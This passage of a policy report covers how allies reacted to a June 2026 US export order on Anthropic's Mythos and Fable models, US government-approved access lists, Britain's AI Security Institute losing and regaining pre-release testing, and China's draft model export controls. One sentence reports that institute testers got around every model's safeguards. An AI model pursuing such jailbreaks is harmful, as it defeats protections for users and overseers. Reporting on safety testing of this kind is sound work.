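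ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but the bill will lapse if it does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Lawmakers have meanwhile tried to attach chip controls to the annual defense act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposal that would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. That proposal would not settle whether a foreigner who uses an American model has received an export.

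## How allied and other governments responded to the June 2026 order

The order cut off allied governments' access to the models, but no government proposed a matching control. Britain asked for an exemption, and Washington refused. France announced new money for AI, the European Commission warned against discrimination, and leaders at the G7 summit in Evian discussed restoring access for "trusted partners". No ally had publicly won an exemption by the time the Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days.

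### Who had Mythos before the order

Few foreign customers can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days. Mythos mattered more to governments because utilities, hospitals and telephone companies could use it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

Foreign access to Mythos was almost as new. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published ten days before the order, describes roughly 50 initial partners and about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. News reports often confused these figures. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) gives 200 institutions across 15 countries, which applies the new group's country count to both groups. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* gives about 150 organizations in all, which leaves out the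 first 50. The best estimate of the total is about 200. Some may never have used the model, because each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

The new partners came from countries including Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. No European bank had the model, though, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The European Commission had been asking Anthropic for access since at least May and still didn't have it.

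### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for a "carve-out" to restore access for British nationals and companies. An administration official said exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to the New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, as Stan reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026).

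Both refusals came from anonymous sources. On the record, the White House said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies". Britain did not get its exemption, so the anonymous sources were right about the result.

Whether an exemption would have been illogical depends on what the order was for. If Lutnick wanted to keep the models from Russian and Chinese military intelligence, he could have exempted British hospitals and agencies at little risk. But if he wanted Anthropic to withdraw a product with faulty safeguards, any exemption would have defeated the purpose. The refusal therefore fits the second explanation better.

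### Complaints from Brussels and Ottawa

The Commission first responded on Sunday, June 14, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). He also said the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns that no single jurisdiction could handle alone. On Monday, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*.

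Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026). He had talked about AI with French President Emmanuel Macron for 45 minutes on the night of the order. Carney, a former central banker, also compared the dependence on a few models to the hidden connections between banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Dayanc's *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* (2026) reports that he said there was still "a good flow of information" with Washington, which had told Canadian officials about its concerns.

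Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands were quieter. *Mythos Export Controls* (Kim, 2026), a South Korean survey of allied reactions, reports complaints from the French, British, Canadian and Belgian governments but none from these three. The South Korean government may have had reason to be cautious, given the American suspicions about a South Korean company with access to Mythos. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that the Dutch party leader Geert Wilders joined the calls for European AI, but he does not speak for the cabinet. The Dutch trade minister lobbied in Washington that month, but about ASML's machines.

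### The trusted-partner proposal at Evian

The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, on June 15, three days after the order. At dinner that evening, several delegations asked American officials, mainly Lutnick, about widening access. Three diplomats described the talks to Reuters, whose account appears in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. Under the proposal, a limited number of "trusted partners" would regain access to leading American models to strengthen their defenses against hackers from rivals such as China.

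The diplomats had not settled who the partners would be, and one said they could be either countries or companies. If Germany were the partner, its government could expect German hospitals, banks and agencies to qualify on common terms, and would have some standing to negotiate those terms. If the partners were companies, Washington could approve one Frankfurt bank and refuse another without consulting Berlin. Clubic points out that in either case the United States would define partner status and could revoke it alone.

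The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) does not include the scheme or mention access to American models. In its one paragraph on frontier AI, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the technology's risks and opportunities further, and a group of cyber experts to share information and identify good practices. The leaders do call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage mostly about energy.

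The G7 leaders agreed on a paragraph about finance and cybersecurity but on nothing about who could use the models, so two press accounts that seem to conflict are both right. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a joint statement pledging closer coordination, while DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) says there was no joint declaration.

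At his closing press conference, Macron announced a more ambitious plan. The democracies would spend the coming months building a "platform for discussion and cooperation" with common standards for frontier models, and ministers would meet in September to finalize it (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He said the leaders had agreed on this, though none of the nine statements they adopted was devoted to frontier models. He also expected progress within weeks on access to American models, according to Japan Today.

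The heads of the main American laboratories attended a working lunch on the last day. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Sam Altman of OpenAI told them to make the rules themselves rather than leave that to companies like his. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that European use of the best models was in America's interest too. She also praised American efforts to make developers release powerful models responsibly. Her praise came five days after the order, which suggests she did not think the control itself was unjustified.

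Macron had a similar position. Al Jazeera reports that he called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", but he also wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and people who might threaten public security. In the 1990s the Commission had mostly seen encryption as a protection, whereas in June 2026 European leaders largely agreed with Washington about the danger of frontier models. They objected to being treated as part of that danger.

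Lutnick lifted the order less than two weeks after the summit, which removed the urgent reason for a trusted-partner scheme. The scheme's supporters had not yet agreed on what counted as a partner.

### What France paid for

France backed its words with money more clearly than any other ally. On June 16 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced an additional €655 million for AI infrastructure, computing, research and companies. He also promised an AI assistant, built on models from the French company Mistral, for one million of the state's 2.6 million civil servants. The domestic intelligence agency would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision. According to Boursorama's *IA : la France tourne le dos à Palantir* (2026), Lecornu said France could not depend on the goodwill of partners able to cut off its supply.

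Much of this was under way before the order. Officials had already tested the assistant with 10,000 civil servants for several months, according to CommentCaMarche's *Pour une IA souveraine, le Gouvernement déploie son ChatGPT français dans l'administration* (2026). Lecornu also spoke on the eve of VivaTech, a large Paris technology fair, when a French government would want an AI announcement anyway. The order gave him a better argument for the plan and perhaps a larger audience, but he is unlikely to have put together the whole program in four days.

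The sums are also small by the standards of frontier AI. The assistant should cost about €700,000, or 70 cents for each civil servant it is meant to reach. By May, Anthropic had agreed to rent computing power from one supplier for $1.25 billion a month, according to AI Frontiers, so the whole €655 million would cover less than three weeks of that bill. Patrick Martin, the head of France's main employers' federation, called the investment insufficient. The money can help French offices summarize files and draft emails without an American supplier, but it would not buy a replacement for Mythos.

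### The Commission's draft laws and its powers over developers

Earlier in June, before Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commission had presented plans that would favor European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The plans therefore reflect what the Commission already wanted. Virkkunen cited the order as a reason for their "swift adoption", but the European Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate the final texts. AI Frontiers reports that the EU had repeatedly delayed its cloud and AI law and scaled down its plans for very large AI data centers.

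The EU would also gain a more direct means of pressure on August 2, 2026, when the Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier said in May that once those powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. The office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament that Anthropic would fall under her jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU.

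That threat was aimed at Anthropic's reluctance and would work less well against an American export control. If the AI Office had demanded access to Mythos 5 in August with the June order still in force, Anthropic would have needed an American license to comply. The Commission could have penalized the company for refusing, but it could not have made Lutnick issue the license. Anthropic might then have pressed Washington for an exemption, or kept the model out of Europe and left the office with less to regulate. Giving regulators access also would not have let a hospital in Lyon use the model to check its software.

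Researchers proposed stronger forms of leverage. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models like Mythos. He wanted it to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centers and backed by credible trade threats. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* contrasts his view with that of Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who argued that Europe must build its own models because Washington can shut off American ones at any time. AI Frontiers suggested that Europe host more of the computing power American laboratories need, and noted that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

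Being a large customer may not help much. Ballesteros and Lundblad argue in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (2026) that it gives a buyer influence over a company that wants its money, but less over a government acting on security grounds. They recommend contracts that penalize withdrawing a service and provide fallback access to essential assets. The penalties would at least pay for some of the disruption. A fallback copy of the weights would be far more useful, but under an order like Lutnick's, handing it over would also require a license.

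By July 1, after the controls had ended, the Commission was again asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. Meanwhile, it was using GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI, which had offered access in May. OpenAI is also an American company, and it had just limited its next model at the US government's request. Regnier said the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" in the technology talks that were starting with Washington, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

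### India, the Emirates and Chinese models

India is not a treaty ally of the United States, and the January 2025 rule had put it in the middle tier. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at Evian, asked for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Clubic reports that he wanted democracies to have unrestricted access so they could protect their critical infrastructure. Modi's request went further than Starmer's, which was for a British exception.

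The United Arab Emirates could not have qualified under Modi's test. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, asked instead for "trusted partners and strategic partners" to be included in the process. He told Axios that these partners could then apply "similar standards in controlling such technologies", rather than have controls imposed on them. The offer was sensible for a country that buys large numbers of American chips, and it was closer to a promise of cooperation on controls than anything Britain or Canada said in public.

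China could benefit without making any diplomatic offer, because its developers were already publishing capable open-weight models. Once a foreign government has downloaded one, neither the United States nor China can switch it off. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models would make "an attractive back-up" for some uses. But he also thought no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in chips and data centers to make the Trump administration hesitate. Users also have no guarantee of getting the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing their weights.

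### Why nobody copied the order

The table groups the public responses by the four options a partner state has. It leaves out Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose governments took no prominent public position.

| Government | Exemption or wider access | Switching suppliers | Regulatory leverage | Matching control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Asked for a national exemption | — | — | None |
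| European Commission | Asked for treatment as a trusted partner | Draft laws from before the order; used an OpenAI model | AI Act powers from August 2026 | None |
| France | Sought wider access at the G7 | €655 million and a Mistral assistant | — | None |
| Canada | — | Called for diversification | — | None |
| India | Asked for broad access | — | — | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Asked for partners to be included | — | — | None, but spoke of "similar standards" |

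The last column is unsurprisingly empty, since Lutnick had not asked anyone to copy the order and his letter offered allies no reward for doing so. By contrast, the United States had offered a license exception for quantum computers to reward countries that matched its control. A British version of the June order would have restricted British models, none of which was comparable to Mythos, without giving British users access to the American ones.

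The order was also hard for other countries to copy into law because it named two products of one company and contained no general definition of the models to be controlled. Macron's proposed platform could in time have produced such a definition, since common standards for judging models are a first step toward common controls. But he presented it as a way for democracies to share access and security information, and did not propose that France require licenses for exporting Mistral's models.

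### The cost to America's own AI exports

The order worked against another Trump administration policy. In July 2025, Trump had created a program to sell allies complete packages of American AI, including infrastructure, tools and models. Companies in the program get faster export license reviews, priority for federal credit and help from American diplomats. Applications were due on June 30, 2026, the same day Lutnick withdrew the order.

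Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, concluded that the program's strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government", in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. A technology industry source said foreign customers will hesitate to commit to a system if they think Washington can disable it. Macron warned the Americans that "we won't buy" their models if Washington can turn them off overnight, DW reports. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation and national security.

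In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Cameron Kerry (2026) argues that the June order "brands allies as adversaries". He compares it to the US response in 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden leaked American surveillance files. President Obama tried to calm Americans by saying that one surveillance program did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers started looking for local data centers, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Kerry adds that 46 countries were already putting public money into some 135 projects to build their own AI.

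The Snowden precedent supports the opposite conclusion nearly as well. More than a decade later, the EU says that companies outside the bloc still provide over 80 percent of its digital products and services. Europeans were angry, but most customers stayed because American products were better or cheaper. The same thing seemed to happen faster in June 2026. In the week before Lutnick lifted the order, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains and minerals.

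The order also did little immediate damage that would drive customers away. According to AI Frontiers, most European businesses did not need the most capable Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 could do similar work and remained available. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the order might be a one-off, though he expected exporters to prepare for part of their system becoming unavailable.

On the evidence so far, the allies had no equally good supplier to switch to, and Macron's warning about lost sales looks exaggerated. But the June order turned off an American service, which the surveillance scandal did not, so a careful customer now has a reason to pay for a second supplier while keeping the first. That would cost American companies some revenue and make the next cut-off less effective, because a customer with a tested backup could use it while waiting for service to return.

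Governments had begun to plan for that possibility by late summer. In August the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika.

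## Government-approved access lists and the cut-off of Britain's testing institute

In late June, a few days before Lutnick lifted the order against Anthropic, the Trump administration also began restricting new AI models by asking developers to hold them back, rather than by requiring licenses. White House officials first asked OpenAI to give its next model to only a few approved companies. They later asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, until US officials had reviewed them. They dropped the request about Britain in October after British lobbying.

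### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a plan for reviewing new models, on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that he had called off a signing in late May, saying he disliked parts of the order and feared it would hurt the United States in its race with China. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, and officials had debated making government approval mandatory. The signed version offers developers a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

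The review applies to "covered frontier models". Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, whereas it could check the computing threshold in the January 2025 rule itself in advance. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

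A developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. If those partners were due to get the model on October 1, for example, government testers could start on September 1. The public gets the model after the partners, and Trump set no limit on how long that gap could last. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that the US government comes ahead of every other partner. Even the most favored ally would therefore get access later than the US government.

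Trump did not restrict trusted partners to American organizations, but he did not mention allied governments either. He wanted to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access. He also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorized a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In Just Security's view, he could not have created such a requirement without a statute, and the courts would quickly block any attempt to do so.

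### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

Officials had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, but in late June two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

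OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. OpenAI described them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean merely that it sent officials a list. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. On July 8, the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

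During the preview, an Ohio bank outside the group had no more access than a German bank. But the group seems to have been American, since the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as a small set of US companies.

### Who chooses the partners

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the latest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, developers had chosen the companies themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak, a similar program for its cybersecurity model. A White House official responded that the government did not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be literally true, because choosing a model's early users is different from approving its release.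 But the denial is hard to accept for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had planned an open launch, held it back at the government's request and went ahead only after officials agreed.

The government has not published its rules for choosing partners. Lutnick gave no criteria in his June 26 letter on Mythos 5, according to GovConWire. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret, and several senators wrote to ask for details. It was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, The Information reported. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes confusion about the program outside the administration but says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America."

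### Requests backed by the June order

Critics on the left and right call this a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to one, though no single step created it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made a similar argument when Trump signed the executive order, and its June 26 post treats the limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the GPT-5.6 request showed that the administration was making policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* expected participation in the framework to be close to mandatory, because a developer that refused would risk its reputation and invite national-security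 scrutiny.

The administration has the stronger legal argument. It published no license requirement for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching the model to everyone on June 26. But OpenAI also had to consider what would happen if it refused. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had left Fable 5 online after officials asked it to act, and Commerce had imposed a worldwide license requirement the same day. After that, a request from the administration was close to an instruction, so the critics are mostly right about the effect.

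Calling the arrangement "licensing" overstates the protection it gives companies. A company that wants an export license can file an application, which BIS has to judge under published regulations, but a company left off the trusted-partner list has no known form to file and no written refusal to appeal. The courts would not be much help either, despite Just Security's confidence in them, because when a developer agrees to a government request, its customers have no order to challenge.

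The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main worry is secrecy. It suggests that officials could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's, without telling anyone. It offers no evidence that officials have done anything like this.

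Secrecy also makes it harder for allies to cooperate. An informal request has no list of exempt countries for an ally to join. A government that wanted to match US controls on models could not copy a classified threshold or an unpublished framework unless Washington shared it privately.

### What foreign organizations could get

In early June, before the order, Anthropic said it intended future expansions of Glasswing to cover organizations "in the US and overseas". Its newest partners at the time included organizations in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. The partners the government approved on June 26 were all from the United States, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes. Anthropic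 said through the summer that it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad, but when it launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, only American organizations could use it.

| Model | Who could use it at first | Known foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, from June 26 | More than 100 American institutions | Foreign employees of those institutions |
| GPT-5.6, from June 26 | About 20 companies, apparently American | Broad release after July 8 |
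| GPT-6 Astra, September | General public | AISI tested it before release |
| Mythos 5.1, from September 1 | A set of US organizations | None at launch |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted organizations that apply | No nationality condition announced |

Anthropic restricted remote access to Mythos but in effect sold some of its outputs widely, so foreign companies may have had an indirect route to the model. On August 21 it let Enterprise customers use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of weaknesses with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers never prompt the model themselves, so they can't ask it to write an attack. The company announced no nationality condition for the scans, so a hospital in Lyon with an Enterprise subscription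 could presumably have checked its software this way, even though it could not have had a Mythos account.

By late November Anthropic was inviting security teams and life scientists to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through its own verification programs. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* does not limit applications to Americans, but it names no foreign organization that has been accepted.

### Britain's institute loses Mythos 5.1

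AISI had a better claim to early access than almost any other foreign body. Britain set it up in 2023, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government agency of its kind. Developers voluntarily let it test their models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarizes the results of two years of this testing, which AISI published in December 2025. Its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

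On June 16, four days after the order against Anthropic, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The order still applied to British users despite AISI's early access.

Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not explain why. British national-security officials feared this was the start of a trend, and some suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, according to the Financial Times report summarized by Minval Politika. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before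 its release.

In late September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

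If that was the policy, it is unclear why AISI got early access to GPT-6 Astra. The request was about who tested first, so perhaps US testers had already finished with the model. The request probably explains why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, but the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organizations.

The official's reason makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws is dangerous to any system that has them, and a government may want to repair its own systems before more people get the model. But a British testing agency is an unlikely attacker, and keeping it out means fewer experts check the safeguards. The US government could use the help, since Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said its own testing body, CAISI, lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies, though it had completed more than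 40 evaluations by May (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

The news embarrassed Prime Minister Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor. He had spent that week at the United Nations presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that could lead work on common AI principles, with AISI in a leading role. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". British officials publicly played down the request and said they were working closely with Washington.

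### The October reversal

On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the change in a speech the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. The administration's growing interest in AI safety may also have contributed to the reversal. Two days before the Telegraph report, its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

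Washington refused Britain a national exemption in June but in October granted a smaller request, restoring access for one government institute, AISI. The institute's findings also help American developers fix their models, and its expertise probably made the request easier to grant. But that expertise had not prevented the cut-off, and the reversal did not help British banks or hospitals that wanted to use Mythos.

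The arrangement also looks fragile. Washington has allowed but not required developers to share their models with AISI, so the institute needs the continued consent of both the White House and each company. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that AISI would test the latest models. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether it does. In January, Narayan had told Parliament that the government does not give a running commentary on which models AISI is testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

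A University of Surrey paper on the June order recommends that Britain negotiate government-to-government guarantees of access instead of relying on commercial contracts. The October deal was between governments, but neither side has published terms that Britain could hold the next US administration to. Narayan's speech was also due to argue for developing more technology in Britain, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Neither government has said that Washington asked Britain for a matching control in return.

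## China's October 2026 draft controls on its own models

China proposed export controls on its own AI models on October 16, 2026, five days after The Telegraph reported that British testers could again get early access to American models. Under the draft, Chinese companies would need a license to send their most capable models abroad, but foreign customers could keep using those models over the internet. Chinese companies already have to register such transfers in advance. The license requirement was still a proposal in early December.

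### Forty additions to an old catalogue

Since 2001 China has kept a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies need a license to export a restricted technology. According to Mondaq's 2025 guide to China's technology export rules, science officials first review the technology, the provincial commerce department then gives provisional approval, and the company can then sign a contract before applying for the license itself.

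The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology propose 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Six of the AI entries are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the proposed prohibitions, which include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or defense systems, high-performance agents used in such settings, and certain systems for verifying whether media are genuine. China would also prohibit exports of models trained on its "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law.

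The restricted entries are more commercial. They cover the core technology of large models, advanced agents, tools for finding software flaws, and the design of AI chips made with 14-nanometer or finer processes. Other entries cover translation systems for languages spoken in China and technology for computing clusters with more than 10,000 AI accelerators.

### Any one of three thresholds is enough

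Early reports disagreed about which models would need a license. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes models trained on "important data" that also either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis (2026), this description combines two separate entries in the draft.

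The first entry covers the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a "global leading" level, which a note defines as the world's top ten.

The second entry covers models of any size trained on important data, which China's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A small model trained on confidential power grid records could need a license under this entry, while a model with 3 trillion parameters trained only on public web pages would need one under the first.

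The second entry has two exceptions. One applies if the important data are lawfully available to the public. The other applies if the important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, one of which is that the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers. A model that qualifies for either exception is still covered if it falls under the first entry.

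"Core technology" includes a model's weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and architecture, as well as methods for improving training or making the finished model run faster. A company could therefore need a license to share its training code even if it kept the weights in China.

The 10²⁶-operation threshold matches the one in the January 2025 US rule, but it would currently cover almost no Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that no released Chinese model had reached the threshold by October 20, and that the largest training runs used about a fifth of that number of operations. Four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

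Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they often build large models with few parameters active at a time. The last model's name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters. Only the 95 billion active ones count toward training operations, so the model would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The parameter threshold covers it regardless of how long it trains. Developers could stay just under that threshold, although Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

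The top-ten condition is the broadest and the hardest to apply. The ranking can be for overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Popularity there might be enough to bring a model under the control. A company could start negotiating an export while its model ranked eleventh and need a license by the time it signed.

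### One model, three ways to sell it

In published answers to reporters, the Commerce Ministry said the main test is whether restricted technology leaves China. It did not mention a user's nationality, which was central to the June order against Anthropic.

A company in Hangzhou with an unpublished model of 2.4 trillion parameters would not need a license to run the model there and let a bank in Jakarta send it prompts through an API, because the bank gets answers and the weights stay in China. The ministry treats apps, websites and online software the same way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that this exclusion covers only the service. If the company also emailed the bank controlled technical documents, it would have to assess that transfer separately.

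Suppose the bank complains that the service is slow, and the company copies the weights to its own data center in Singapore. That is an export, even though the company still owns the model and no outsider handles the file. The ministry considers the risk relatively controllable and proposes an automatic license. The company would still need the license if it used a Singapore subsidiary, because Chinese technology export rules do not exempt transfers within a corporate group.

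The company could instead give the weights to an American cloud provider, which would run the model in its own Singapore data center. This is also an export, but the weights would be on machines that another company controls. The ministry has not offered automatic licensing for this arrangement, so the Hangzhou company would presumably need an ordinary license. The bank might not notice any difference between the three services.

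| How the company supplies the model | Do the weights leave China? | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website run from China | No | No license |
| The company's own servers abroad | Yes | Automatic license |
| A foreign company's cloud | Yes | License, apparently by the ordinary procedure |
| Lightweight version on a customer's device | Yes, in reduced form | No license |
| New open-weight release | Yes | Automatic license |

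The exclusion for lightweight versions does not fit the ministry's test well, because a file still leaves the country. The ministry presumably assumes that a model small enough for a phone or laptop reveals much less than the original. But it has not said how far a developer must shrink a model, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on the "lightweight" label alone.

### Published models and new releases

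The draft controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. A foreign cloud provider could therefore host Kimi K3 without Beijing's permission.

A new open-weight release would count as an export of restricted technology if the model met a threshold. The ministry says an automatic license would let such exports go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for issuing automatic licenses for technology. China has used automatic licenses for imported goods since 2004, and they usually take ten working days.

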